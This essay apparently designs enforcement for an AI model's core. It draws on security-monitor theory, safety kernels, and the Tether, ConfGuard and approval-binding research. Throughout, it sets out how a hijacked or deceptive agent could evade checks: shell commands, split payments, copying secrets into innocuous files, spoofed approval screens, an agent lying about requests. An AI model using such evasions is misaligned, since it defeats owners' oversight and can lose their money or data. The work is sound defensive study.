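*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome on desktop computers separates websites by locking each renderer to one site. The browser process keeps a record of the locks and checks each request for cookies, saved passwords or the use of a microphone permission against the requesting renderer's lock. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome turned on this separation for all desktop users in version 67, partly in response to Spectre, an attack that can read a process's memory without exploiting a browser bug. By version 77, the desktop design also protected against fully compromised renderers.

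Some of Chrome's communication channels limit which requests a renderer can express. For example, the browser process gives a renderer a channel that reaches only its own site's cookies, so the renderer cannot express a request for the bank's cookies. The assistant's core could similarly give the agent a channel that deletes files only within the project folder. The core would still have to resolve links, but the agent could no longer directly name a location outside the project, and there would be fewer places where a programmer could forget to enforce R1.

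If a renderer makes a forbidden request, the browser process can terminate it. This is reasonable because an uncompromised renderer has its own checks and should never send such a request. Termination suits an AI agent less well, because a language model that nobody has tampered with may mistakenly send a request to delete the photographs, and an assistant that shut down each time would be hard to use. The core could refuse such requests and terminate the agent only when it sends a message that its software could not have produced while working properly.

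A core can identify senders by their channels only if each sender has its own, and Chrome's extensions once broke this condition. An extension could insert a script into a web page that requested data from other sites. These requests came from the page's renderer, so the browser process could not tell them from an attacker's. Reis and colleagues were changing the system so that extensions sent such requests from their own processes. The assistant has the same weakness if its window and its agent share a connection, because the core cannot tell what the owner typed from what the agent wrote.

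Adding Site Isolation to an existing browser took five years and about 350 contributors, who added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. A web page can contain frames from several other sites, and even "find in page" had been written to work only when they were all in one process. Site Isolation uses 9 to 13 per cent more memory, but slows page loading by less than 2.25 per cent. Developers of a new assistant can avoid much of this rewriting by separating the agent's work for different owners or projects from the start.

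Some gaps remain. Scripts and images from other sites still enter a renderer, because ordinary pages need them. Android phones have less memory, so Chrome isolates only some sites there. Chromium's threat model lists a few protections as unfinished, including one against a renderer that fakes a user's click to gain extra abilities. Faked clicks are also a problem for approval prompts. Chrome trusts its built-in developer tools because they need access to everything on a page, and it runs them in a separate renderer from websites.

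### Tauri's declared commands

A small team could not repeat Chrome's work for a desktop assistant, but Tauri provides part of it ready-made. Code in a Tauri window can reach the core, which is written in Rust, only by calling commands that the developer has declared. Tauri's *Runtime Authority* describes the component that receives each call and checks whether the caller may use the command. If the caller may not, the command never runs. If it may, the component adds any scopes that apply, such as a list of permitted folders, and passes the call to the command.

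These checks cover only part of what R1 needs. Tauri's *Capabilities* explains that every window may by default use all of the application's own registered commands, so a developer who wants only one window to delete files has to restrict that command. More importantly, Tauri supplies the scope, but the command's own code has to enforce it. A delete command that ignored its list of folders would delete the photographs. Tauri says its system does not protect against incorrect scope checks or anything else a developer writes in the Rust core, where code runs without restriction. For R1, Tauri identifies the caller and finds the command, but the developer still has to resolve the path and close the gap between check and use.

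Tauri also recommends inspecting messages before they reach the core. Its *Isolation Pattern* sends every message through a small script in a sandboxed frame of the web page, which can, for example, reject a path outside the expected folders. The script's output is encrypted with a new key for each run of the program, so other code in the page cannot alter it on the way to the core. The pattern is mainly meant to protect against a malicious library in the page. But the script runs on the web side of the trust boundary, and an attacker who exploited a flaw in the browser component could probably get around it, so the core should check R1 again.

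### Grida's layers

Grida's desktop program loads its interface from the company's website, so malicious code on that site might try to reach the user's files. Local services handle those files in a separate process. The program provides a bridge to these services only on pages in the site's desktop section, so a malicious script on the blog has no bridge to use. The services also require a password that changes each time they start, which keeps out other programs on the same computer. Neither control stops an attacker who runs code inside a desktop page, because that code can use the bridge.

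On macOS and Linux, an operating-system sandbox limits the damage in that case. It denies the services access to login keys, cloud credentials and the network, and the services do not start without it. Windows has no equivalent yet, and Grida's *Desktop agent authority* acknowledges that the file functions still run there, contrary to the program's aim of failing closed.

An earlier version of Grida's *Agent security* described five independent layers and said that if a reviewer compromised any one of them, the other four should still defend the user. The current version says more cautiously that the controls "do not all protect the same authority". This is a better way to assess them, because the bridge's restriction does not protect against another program on the computer, nor the password against a hostile desktop page.

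### Commands that are too wide

All of these checks depend on commands narrow enough for the core to determine what they will do. A shell is a program that carries out typed commands, and a single line of shell text can delete files, copy them, send them elsewhere or start another program. If the assistant's core offers a command that runs any shell line, the agent can delete files without using the delete command, so R1's check never runs. The core still receives a well-formed message from a known sender, but it can no longer determine from the message what will happen.

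Searching a shell command's text for forbidden folders is not enough, because the command can work out a path while it runs or start a script that contains one. Grida's *Agent sandbox wrap* describes an earlier design with this weakness, in which the program protected its private data by rejecting any shell command with an argument that pointed there. In the current design, the operating system confines each command to permitted files, and the program does not run the command if that confinement fails.

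Mozilla similarly advises that if a web page's process needs to change one browser setting, the privileged process should offer a function for that setting, not one that can change any setting. The assistant's developers should likewise offer "delete a file in the project" instead of a shell wherever they can. If the agent does need a shell, for example to run a programmer's tests, the core cannot enforce R1 by reading the request, so the sandbox around the shell has to make the photographs impossible to delete.

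## Which rules a lower layer can enforce

R1 is easy to check because the core needs only one request and the location of one file. Other rules depend on what the agent did earlier, what it will do later or why it is doing it. Suppose the owner adds a third rule to the assistant:

- R3: send nothing out after reading a file marked secret.

The owner marks a tax return and a contract. To judge an outgoing email under R3, the core needs to know what the agent has read as well as what the email contains. The core can still enforce R3, but it can't enforce some other rules that sound just as simple.

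### Safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of monitors that watch a program's steps one at a time and stop the program if the next step would break the policy. Most reference monitors, firewalls and operating-system controls work this way. Such a monitor must decide using only the steps so far and the next one, without information about later steps or what the program would have done with different input.

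Call a sequence of steps a run, and let S be the set of all runs a program can produce. In Schneider's broad definition, a policy P is any yes-or-no test on S. A monitor that watches one run at a time can enforce P only if there is a test p on single runs that meets three conditions:

1. The program obeys the policy exactly when every run passes the test: P(S) ⇔ ∀σ ∈ S: p(σ).
2. No continuation repairs a violation. If τ is a finite run and τσ is τ followed by σ, then ¬p(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬p(τσ).
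3. Every violation shows after finitely many steps. If σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ, then ¬p(σ) ⇒ ∃i: ¬p(σ[..i]).

The second condition exists because a program can halt at any moment. If the monitor let a bad run continue because a later step might repair it, the program could halt before reaching that step.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, which means roughly that some bad thing never happens. If G is the set of permitted runs, then every run outside G has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a permitted run: σ ∉ G ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ G.

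R1 is a safety property because the agent breaks it at the step where it deletes a family photograph, and restoring the photograph from a backup does not undo the violation. R2 is also a safety property, because a payment of 620 dollars without prior approval breaks the rule even if the owner approves it afterwards.

If several monitors each enforce one safety property, together they enforce all of them, so the core can keep R1, R2 and R3 in separate pieces of code. Forbidding extra runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor can also enforce a stricter rule than the owner wanted. A core that refuses every request satisfies all three rules, but it is useless.

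### A security automaton for R3

Schneider used a security automaton to describe what such a monitor has to store. It has a set Q of states, a set Q₀ of starting states, a set I of steps it can read, and a transition function δ that gives the possible next states for each state and step. If there are none, the monitor rejects the step.

The automaton for R3 needs two states, "clean" and "exposed". It starts in "clean" and stays there until the agent reads a secret file, which moves it to "exposed". From "exposed", every step except sending leads back to "exposed". Sending has no transition, so the core rejects it. Here is how it handles five events:

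| Event | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a chapter draft | clean | allow | clean |
| Email the printer | clean | allow | clean |
| Read the tax return, marked secret | clean | allow | exposed |
| Delete an old draft | exposed | allow | exposed |
| Email the printer | exposed | refuse | exposed |

The core allows one email and refuses the other even if the two are identical. In Schneider's basic design, the core would terminate the agent at the last event, but refusing the email and letting the agent continue is enough for R3.

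The automaton is simple, but connecting it to a real assistant is harder. The core must recognise every way to send something, and Schneider warned that some may be buried deep in the program. A payment can carry a message in its reference field, a web search passes words to the search company, and a file saved in a synchronised folder leaves the laptop without being emailed. The agent must also be unable to change the stored state. The developers have to decide when, if ever, "exposed" becomes "clean" again. If each new conversation starts clean, the agent can copy figures from the tax return into a note today and email the note tomorrow.

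### Rules that fall outside

"The agent finishes the task" is not a safety property. However much time the agent has wasted, its next step might still finish the job, so the monitor can never correctly declare a violation. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Likewise, the core could refuse all other work until the agent has paid the printer, but that would not make the agent pay.

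"The agent finishes within an hour" is a safety property, because a violation is visible when the hour ends. But a monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. Schneider concluded that monitors of this kind cannot enforce every safety property. If the limit is a number of program steps instead of minutes, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit.

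General rules about information flow fail for a different reason, which is that no test on single runs can express them. Take the rule "the agent's emails reveal nothing about the tax return". Suppose the return shows either a high or a low income, and the agent sends an email that contains only "yes" or "no". A program that can produce all four combinations obeys the rule, because an outsider who reads either answer can't rule out either income. If a test on single runs could express the rule, all four runs would pass it, and so would any program that produces only some of them. But a program that produces only high-yes and low-no breaks the rule, because its emails always reveal the income.

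A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule in its place, such as R3. Once the agent has read the return, R3 stops both the "yes" and the "no", but it also stops a harmless email about paper sizes.

### Holding an action and releasing it later

Some monitors can do more than stop a program. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker compared automata that end a run with others that can suppress a step without ending the run, or insert steps. An edit automaton can both suppress and insert. The assistant's core behaves like an edit automaton under R2, since it suppresses the 620-dollar payment when the agent requests it and inserts the payment after the owner approves.

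Edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose the owner wants every payment to have an entry in the accounts, and the agent pays first and writes the entry second. A run that ends after the payment breaks the rule, but writing the entry would repair it. A monitor that can only stop the agent must either refuse the payment or risk a missing entry. An edit automaton holds the payment until the agent writes the entry, then carries out both, so no money leaves the account if the entry never comes.

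Holding an action works only if the agent can continue without its result. If the entry needs the bank's confirmation number, the agent waits for the payment while the core waits for the entry. Holding an action can also cause harm, for example if the invoice falls due in the meantime. And the core still cannot insert the actions needed to finish an arbitrary task, because it would have to be able to do the task itself.

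### Safety kernels

Engineers who work on dangerous machinery came to a similar conclusion earlier. A security kernel is a small component that guarantees the security of a larger system. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether such a kernel could also guarantee safety in the ordinary sense, such as not injuring people. He concluded that it could guarantee that certain "faults of commission" will not occur, meaning harmful things the system does, as opposed to necessary things it fails to do.

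*A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) gives two conditions, taken from Rushby's work, for a kernel to enforce a safety rule. The kernel must control everything the rule refers to, and nothing outside the kernel may be able to make the rule false. To establish the second condition, designers generally have to show that ∀α ∈ op*: P(α), where op* is the set of all possible sequences of operations inside or outside the kernel and P is the safety rule. The rule then holds however the rest of the software behaves, so designers don't have to prove anything about that software.

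Ammann's traffic-light kernel keeps at least one of any two conflicting directions red and makes each light stay yellow long enough before it turns red. It does not keep traffic moving. If every light stayed red all day, the first rule would hold, but no one could cross the junction. Ammann treated the minimum length of a green light as a matter of function, and wrote that a kernel does not address functional correctness.

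*Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* (Knight and Wika, 1994) examines how many of a real system's rules a kernel could enforce. It lists 42 rules for an experimental neurosurgery device, which uses magnets to move a small "seed" through a patient's brain, and 43 for a university research reactor. Several resemble R3 because the kernel has to keep a record of earlier events. For instance, the total X-ray dose during an operation must stay below 100 millirem, and an X-ray source must have been off for 0.2 seconds before it comes on again.

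Other rules on their list require an action. For example, the currents in the coils must go to zero if the seed moves faster than 2 millimetres a second. A kernel that controls the coils can do this itself, much as an edit automaton inserts a step, because one fixed response is safe whatever caused the problem. The rule for the reactor's regulating rod is harder to enforce, because the rod's position must change at least once a second according to the reactor's power. A kernel that guaranteed this would have to contain part of the control software. Most of an assistant's duties, such as completing a chapter, are more like the regulating rod than the coils, because no fixed action fulfils them. A payment is closer to the coils, because not making it is a safe default.

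Knight and Wika sorted the rules into twelve categories and chose the six closest to the operation of the devices for their prototype kernel. They left out the others because the benefits were smaller and enforcing them would have made the kernel more expensive, slower and harder to assure. Their work shows that two very different machines need similar kinds of rules. They were still building the prototype, so it doesn't show that a kernel enforced those rules successfully.

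### The semantic gap

A rule usually concerns something people care about, such as a fraudulent payment or a leaked contract, but a low layer of a computer handles bytes, file paths and network addresses. This difference is called the semantic gap.

In the case of the printer's invoice, network equipment handles encrypted bytes on their way to the bank, so it cannot read the amount. The operating system records which process opened the connection. The assistant's core has the amount and the payee, so it can apply R2. But it cannot determine whether the invoice is genuine, and it cannot rely on the agent's claim that it is.

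Requests carry the most meaning at higher layers, but those layers are easier to bypass. A shell command that reaches the bank's website gets around R2, just as one that deletes a file gets around R1. A firewall underneath would still stop the connection, but it would also stop legitimate payments to the bank.

Traffic lights have the same difficulty. A hardware unit outside the controller already checks the lights and requires at least 2.6 seconds between conflicting greens. That minimum has to suit every junction, but an engineer may specify 6 seconds at a particular one, with 4 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red in all conflicting directions. If faulty software waits only 5 seconds, the hardware unit accepts the change, but a kernel inside the controller has the engineer's settings and can reject it. The hardware unit can detect two green lights caused by a short circuit, which the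 kernel cannot, and Ammann recommended using both.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

R2 lets the agent pay a fraudster 310 dollars twice. Each payment is below the limit, but the total is the same as the printer's invoice. The owner can close this gap by requiring approval for any payment that would bring the total paid to one payee within 24 hours above 500 dollars. This rule depends on past payments, but it is still a safety property, and the core only has to keep a running total.

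A rule with memory catches only the patterns its author described, so the agent could evade it by waiting until the next day or dividing the money between two payees. The owner could respond by limiting total payments in a month, but would then have to approve many ordinary purchases. The memory must also cover every route the agent can use to pay. If the laptop and the owner's phone each have a core with its own running total, the agent can spend up to the limit on both.

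Files cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent asks the core to copy the secret contract over report.txt and then upload report.txt to a website. The agent is allowed to copy files within the project and to upload reports. If the core makes the copy itself, the agent never reads the contract, so the automaton for R3 stays in the "clean" state and the core uploads the contract as report.txt.

The core could count copying as reading. That would stop the leak, but after one such copy the agent could send nothing, not even a public status page. Labeling each file and passing the label on with every copy is more precise. The upload of report.txt would then fail because its contents came from the contract, while other files could still go out. File labels also persist after a conversation ends. However, it is hard to determine which data a command has moved, especially if the command is a line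 of shell text.

### Tether

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor that determines what a shell command does by running it. The researchers, most of them at Google, built it for coding agents that need a full command line. Tether handles each command in four steps:

1. It runs the command on a temporary layer above the real files. The command can read the originals, but its changes go only to the layer.
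2. It records the command's system calls, which show the files it reads and writes and the programs it starts. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. It translates this record into a sequence of simple actions, such as read, copy or upload. There are eleven kinds.
4. It checks the sequence against the policy. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

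The file changes therefore work like the held steps of an edit automaton. Network requests can't wait until the command ends, because the command may need the reply to continue. When a request reaches the proxy, Tether checks everything up to that point and either forwards the request or drops it. It can't take back a request it has already forwarded.

System calls do not show which bytes went where. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the second file may or may not contain data from the first. Tether treats it as if it does. This is over-approximation, in which the monitor attributes effects to a command that the command may not have had, so that it does not miss any the command did have. As a result, the monitor sometimes refuses harmless work.

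For confidentiality, Tether's example policy uses four labels in rising order: Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. Write L(f) for the label of file f, T for the label of everything the agent has read into its own context, and ⊔ for the higher of two labels. Leaving aside the labels on folders, the main steps are:

- If the agent reads f, T becomes T ⊔ L(f).
- If a command copies f to g, L(g) becomes L(f), and T stays the same.
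- The agent may upload f to an outside site only if T ⊔ L(f) is Public.

In the paper's example, an agent first uploads a public report, which Tether allows. The agent then copies a sensitive inventory over the report, which raises the report's label to Sensitive. When the agent repeats the exact same upload command, Tether refuses it. Tether also refuses the upload if the agent passes the inventory through several temporary files, because each copy carries the label. The agent can still upload a different public report.

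Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two sets of coding-agent tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. It blocked all 344 runs that contained an attack, and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7 per cent. They compared it with Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model to judge each command. Auto Mode blocked 91.6 per cent of the attacks and 9.7 per cent of the harmless runs. Given Tether's policy in writing, it blocked 3.5 per cent of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether did, but only 89.2 per cent of the attacks. It also missed attacks inside scripts, whose effects are not visible on the command line.

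The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, because Sistla and colleagues removed the others before the comparison. Some of the removed runs used databases or background processes, which Tether can block outright but cannot yet follow in detail. Others contained attacks that break no rule about files or networks, such as planting a flaw in code the agent is allowed to edit. The researchers put 28.2 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 per cent of LinuxArena runs in this group, and accept that no formal monitor can stop such attacks without making the agent much less useful.

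The false-alarm figure may also be optimistic. The researchers revised their policy over several rounds, using benchmark runs to find rules that blocked too much, so a new kind of work would probably cause more refusals. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected files that the task had not asked for, which many owners would want to hear about anyway. Another 17 came from searches through all folders that opened secret files, whether or not the agent used their contents. Tether replayed recorded runs, so the test also does not show how well an agent would have worked around a refusal.

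When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most refusals block harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, 100,000 runs would include 100 attacks. At its measured rates, Tether would block all 100, but it would also block about 4,700 harmless runs, so only about 2 per cent of its refusals would be of real attacks. An owner who has to review each refusal may soon stop reading them carefully.

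Tether also depends on a lot of code. Sistla and colleagues proved properties of the policy engine mathematically, but the trusted computing base includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the temporary file layer, the proxy and the code that translates system calls into actions. The translation code had gaps. For example, Tether did not track hard links, which give a file a second name. In a test with an agent instructed to get past the monitor, 40 per cent of attacks on an early version succeeded. After repairs, none of the attacks on the third version succeeded, though the test covered only ten tasks and excluded actions that Tether does not model.

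### ConfGuard

When a request concerns a physical machine, the core can compare it with what the machine can do. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applies this to agents that schedule industrial maintenance. Such an agent receives an estimate of how many more operating cycles a machine will last, looks up the procedure and raises a work order. An attacker might plant instructions in the manual or slightly alter the sensor readings. A work order based on three remaining cycles for a healthy machine would be wrong and expensive, even if it came from the right agent, used a permitted tool and had the proper form.

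ConfGuard relies on the fact that, without repairs, a machine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The estimate has an upper cap, though, and may stay there for a while when a machine is new. The monitor keeps the last few estimates it accepted, subtracts the cycles that have passed since each, and takes the median, A. Below the cap, a new estimate f gets the score s = max(−ℓ, |f − A|), where ℓ is the lower end of the estimate's error range. If s exceeds a threshold, ConfGuard passes the case to a person.

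Suppose the estimates from one to five cycles ago were 61, 62, 63, 64 and 65. Subtracting the number of cycles elapsed since each estimate gives 60 every time, so A is 60. A new estimate of 90 is 30 above A, which could mean that someone is hiding a coming failure. An estimate of 20 is 40 below A and could lead to a needless replacement. A rule that accepted any estimate between zero and the cap would pass both. Arunkumar and colleagues tried a fixed range first and found that it missed attacks that made a failing machine look healthy.

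A second check runs after the agent has decided. A fixed procedure uses the same estimate to work out how urgent the maintenance is, and ConfGuard rejects the agent's work order if the agent assigned a different urgency. The agent gets one more attempt before a person takes over.

On 10,196 samples from NASA's simulated jet-engine data, the first check reduced a hidden attacker's reach from 52.9 to 4.6 per cent on healthy engines, and from 15.1 per cent to zero on failing ones. It sent 2.7 per cent of normal samples to a person, against a target of 5 per cent. With both checks around an agent running Qwen3-14B, planted text never changed the urgency of a work order, compared with 29 per cent of the time when the only defence was a carefully written prompt. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that this result follows from the design, because the second check rejects any urgency that the fixed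 procedure did not produce. The result for altered sensor readings is more informative, since those attacks still succeeded 12 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent with the prompt.

This approach needs a reliable model of what can happen, which is possible for an engine because its wear is unusually predictable. The assistant's core has no comparable model of how many drafts an owner should delete in a week. Even in a maintenance system, the model covers only part of each request, so ConfGuard does not stop planted text that leaves the urgency correct but changes another field of the work order.

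## Approvals and rule changes when the screen cannot be trusted

The owner can loosen a restriction for a single payment by approving it under R2, or for all later requests by changing the policy, for example by raising the 500-dollar limit or adding a second folder to R1. An assistant needs both approvals and policy changes because no owner can foresee every payment or folder their work will require.

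Approvals and rule changes both come from a person, who normally reads and clicks in the front end. The core is supposed to stop an attacker who controls the front end from getting around the safety rules. But if it treats whatever the front end sends as the owner's decision, that attacker can get past R2 without finding a mistake in the core.

### A 40-dollar question about a 4,000-dollar payment

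Suppose a malicious library has taken over the assistant's window and sends the core a request to pay 4,000 dollars to an account the owner has never used. R2 applies, so the core stores the payee and the amount and has the window request the owner's approval. The window displays "Pay 40 dollars to the printer?" The owner clicks "Approve", the window reports the click, and the core pays 4,000 dollars. The core followed R2, and nobody changed the payment after the approval, but the window had shown the owner a different payee and amount.

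The window could also report a click that the owner never made. Requiring a password does little to prevent this, because the owner would type it into the window, which could store and reuse it. A one-time code from the owner's phone works only once, but it isn't tied to a particular payment. If the owner typed in a code to approve a payment of 40 dollars, the window could submit it to the core as approval for the 4,000-dollar payment.

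Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who has taken over the agent cannot produce the approval, and if the approval covers exactly the action that the system then carries out. European rules for online payments already require this match between approval and action, under the name "dynamic linking". The payer must see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and a change to either invalidates the code.

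### Binding an approval to one request

The core can meet both conditions in six steps:

1. It puts the request into a standard form, with the function name, the payee, the amount and every other argument, and stores it.
2. It computes a digest of the stored request. A digest is a short number that changes if any part of the request changes, and nobody can feasibly find two requests with the same one.
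3. It writes the question itself from the stored request: "Pay 4,000 dollars to this account, which you have never paid before?"
4. It shows the question over a trusted path, a channel between a person and the core that the front end can neither read nor alter.
5. It accepts an answer only over that path, and ties the answer to the digest, to a number it will never use again and to an expiry time.
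6. It checks all three, marks the approval as used and carries out the stored request.

The owner now sees 4,000 dollars and can refuse. If the agent changes the payee after an approval, the digest no longer matches and the core rejects the payment. Each approval works only once, so it can't pay the printer twice. Approvals also expire. Otherwise, if the owner approved the invoice, the payment stalled, and the owner settled the bill some other way, the old approval could pay it again three weeks later.

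Kodathala and colleagues built a system of this kind, called ASU. A gateway on a separate machine serves as the core. The owner answers on a phone, which signs the digest with a passkey, a secret key stored on the phone. The question lists every recipient, makes invisible characters visible, and confines the agent's explanation to a box marked untrusted.

In scripted tests with a simulated approver, attacks that changed the arguments after approval always succeeded when the approval covered only a session, and never succeeded against ASU. In another test, the agent lied about what it was requesting. This attack succeeded 54 per cent of the time when the approver saw the agent's description, and 3 per cent of the time when the gateway wrote the question.

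Both of those last figures assume an approver who carefully compares the question with the task. When the simulated approver believed the agent's explanation, ASU did no better than a question written by the agent. Removing the explanation reduced successful attacks from 54 to 5 per cent. The assistant's core should therefore probably leave out the agent's reasons for a payment and give facts from its own records, such as when the owner last paid that account. None of these tests involved people, so they show what each design makes possible but are weak evidence of how often a real owner would notice a wrong amount.

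Kodathala and colleagues also modelled the exchange in Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. Their proof that the person approved what the gateway carried out needs three assumptions: that the person decides from the gateway's text, that only the owner's device can register the owner's first key, and that the page on the phone displays the same request that the phone signs. Tamarin found an attack whenever they dropped one of these. The last assumption is needed because a passkey device does not itself display what it signs.

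Many agent products fall well short of this. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent frameworks and could measure binding in eight. In four of those eight, the action could change between approval and execution.

### Trusted paths in existing systems

The US Department of Defense (1985) included requirements for trusted paths in its criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, which sorted systems into classes. According to the department's *Orange Book Appendices*, a class B2 system had to give users a trusted path for logging in, and only the user could start it. Class B3, the next one up, extended the path to other exchanges that needed a definite connection between the user and the trusted computing base, such as a change in the user's security level. Either side could start the exchange, and the path had to be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". R2 needs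 the B3 kind, because the core has to start the exchange when a large payment arrives.

A secure attention key lets the user open a trusted path to the operating system, which always handles that key or combination of keys itself. On Windows the combination is Ctrl+Alt+Delete. ManageEngine's *How to Enable Secure Logon (Ctrl+Alt+Delete)* explains that it switches to a security screen that ordinary programs cannot reliably imitate or intercept. Without this protection, a malicious program could display a copy of the login box and collect the password. The key protects only people who remember to press it, since someone who sees a convincing box may start typing. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* notes that dropping the requirement makes logging in easier for people with certain physical impairments but exposes them to this kind of theft.

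When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows by default shows the approval prompt on the secure desktop, a separate screen where only trusted system processes run. Microsoft's *User Account Control* says this guards against fake prompts and against fake mouse pointers that trick a user into clicking "Allow" by mistake.

The secure desktop would not solve R2's problem by itself. An assistant's core that runs as an ordinary program cannot draw on it. The usual Windows prompt asks whether a program may have administrator rights without listing what the program will do with them, so one "yes" can permit many actions. The separate screen also interferes with remote support. Microsoft's *User Account Control* documentation describes another setting that lets remote-assistance programs turn off the secure desktop so that a remote helper can see the prompt and enter a password.

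A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency and signs transactions with them. If it has its own screen and buttons, it can display a transaction and take the owner's answer without relying on the computer. Such a device is close to what R2 needs, as long as it can describe the transaction in terms its owner understands.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet controlled by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program moved funds only after at least three authorised people had signed. The signers used a web interface from another company, Safe{Wallet}. The security firm Sygnia traced the attack to malicious code from Safe{Wallet}'s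 infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's infrastructure, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how the altered interface behaved normally until Bybit was about to make a transaction from this wallet. The interface then showed the signers what looked like a routine internal transfer, but gave them a different request to sign, one that handed control of the wallet to the attackers. The signers approved it, and the wallet's program checked that the signatures were valid and carried out the request.

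The wallet therefore enforced its signature rule. The binding also worked, because the signatures covered the transaction that the wallet's program carried out. The attack succeeded because the signers relied on a screen that the attackers controlled. Requiring five signatures would have added little if all five people had read the same interface. Extra signers protect against one dishonest colleague or one stolen key, but they can check a transaction independently only if each has a trustworthy way to see its contents.

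Better hardware is less certain to have prevented the theft. Rivas and colleagues think a wallet with a readable display can help even when the signer's computer is fully compromised. However, the harmful instruction was nested inside a larger request, and the standard format they examined does not turn nested instructions into plain language. Bybit had also made a legitimate transaction of a similar form the month before. A careful signer with a good device might therefore still have approved the request.

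Rivas and colleagues preferred to limit what the wallet could do, and also suggested a separate service to check transactions against fixed policies. Bybit mostly needed simple transfers, and a wallet program limited to those could have described each one in full on a small screen. The assistant's core has the same advantage when it offers a narrow payment command, because one line can describe everything the command will do, which is not true of shell text.

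### Brightwave's broker

Brightwave, a company that sells AI research agents, runs its agent in the cloud but lets it work with files on the customer's computer. *Giving a Cloud Agent Hands on Your Machine* describes Brightwave's "host broker", a separate process on that computer that checks every operation against permissions the user has granted. The desktop application, or shell, passes messages to the broker and draws the consent prompts.

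The broker receives messages on two channels. One carries the agent's requests, all of which the broker checks. The other carries control messages, such as a report that the user has just picked a folder. The broker accepts these without checking them, because each is supposed to represent a decision a person has already made. The design depends on the shell sending a control message only after a real user action. A hijacked agent cannot reach the control channel, so it can request access to a folder but can't grant itself that access. This protects well against prompt injection, which was Brightwave's main concern.

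The broker relies on the shell for every new permission, so it does not protect against a compromised shell when permissions are granted. The shell could ask the user to share one folder and then report another to the broker. It could also report a choice when nobody had clicked anything, or describe a dangerous command as harmless. The shell is therefore part of the trusted computing base for new permissions. Brightwave's statement that the security boundary "was never in the frontend" is true of the checks on the agent's requests, but not of new permissions.

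Other parts of the design limit the damage. Nobody can grant access to the home directory as a whole, to system directories or to stored credentials. Picking a folder lets the agent read its files and add new ones, but not overwrite any. Commands run in a sandbox with no network access and can write only inside the granted folder. A false report could therefore expose a folder of contracts to a hijacked agent, but not the user's login keys.

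High-risk actions also need an approval that Brightwave's server has recorded. Pending requests survive restarts, because users close their laptops and come back hours later, and a restart might accidentally approve or deny a request held only in memory. Requests expire after some hours.

According to Brightwave, this prevents a compromised client from clicking "yes" on the user's behalf. The client can no longer skip the approval step, but the user's answer still has to reach the server through some screen. Brightwave does not explain how the server distinguishes a person's answer from one the client made up, or which component writes the question. If the client both writes the question and relays the answer, the 40-dollar trick still works. Brightwave could fix this by having the broker open the folder picker itself and the server send its questions to the user's phone.

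### Who may change the rules

An approval releases one payment, while a policy change can release every payment from then on, so the change needs at least as much protection. If the window could raise R2's limit to 5,000 dollars, an attacker would not need anyone's approval for the 4,000-dollar payment. The agent should have no way to change the policy, so the operating system must also protect the file that holds it.

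The Orange Book separated the people who ran a computer from those who set its rules. Class B2 systems had separate operator and administrator functions, and in class B3 an administrator had to take a distinct, recorded action before using any security powers. A laptop's owner does both jobs but can still keep them apart, for example by using a separate password or passkey only to loosen rules. The owner must enter that password over a trusted path, since a compromised window could otherwise record it. The core should also describe the effect of the change, because "The agent will be able to delete everything in your home folder, including Photos" is much clearer than "Change project folder?"

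Tightening a rule needs less protection than loosening one. A change tightens the policy if the new policy allows no request that the current one forbids, as when the owner lowers the payment limit or picks a project folder inside the old one. Since forbidding more never breaks a safety property, the core can accept such a change from the window at once and make any other change wait for the separate password or a restart. If the core cannot determine which kind a change is, it should treat it as a loosening.

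An owner who lowers the limit from 500 dollars to 50 by mistake needs the password to restore it, because undoing a tightening counts as loosening the rule. A compromised window could also lower the limit to zero. That would not break R2, but the owner would have to approve every payment, however small, and might stop reading the questions.

When a policy has several authors, the core can similarly apply the strictest rule. According to Microsoft, Windows uses the secure desktop if any one of three settings requires it. If an employer and an employee both set a payment limit for the assistant, the core would apply the lower one, so neither could loosen the other's limit.

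Owners often want something between a single approval and a permanent change. ASU offers a box marked "allow similar". When the owner ticks it, the gateway creates a permission for the same payee, with upper limits on the amount, the number of uses and the duration. An owner who approves 620 dollars for the printer could use this to let the agent pay the printer again without allowing payments to any other account.

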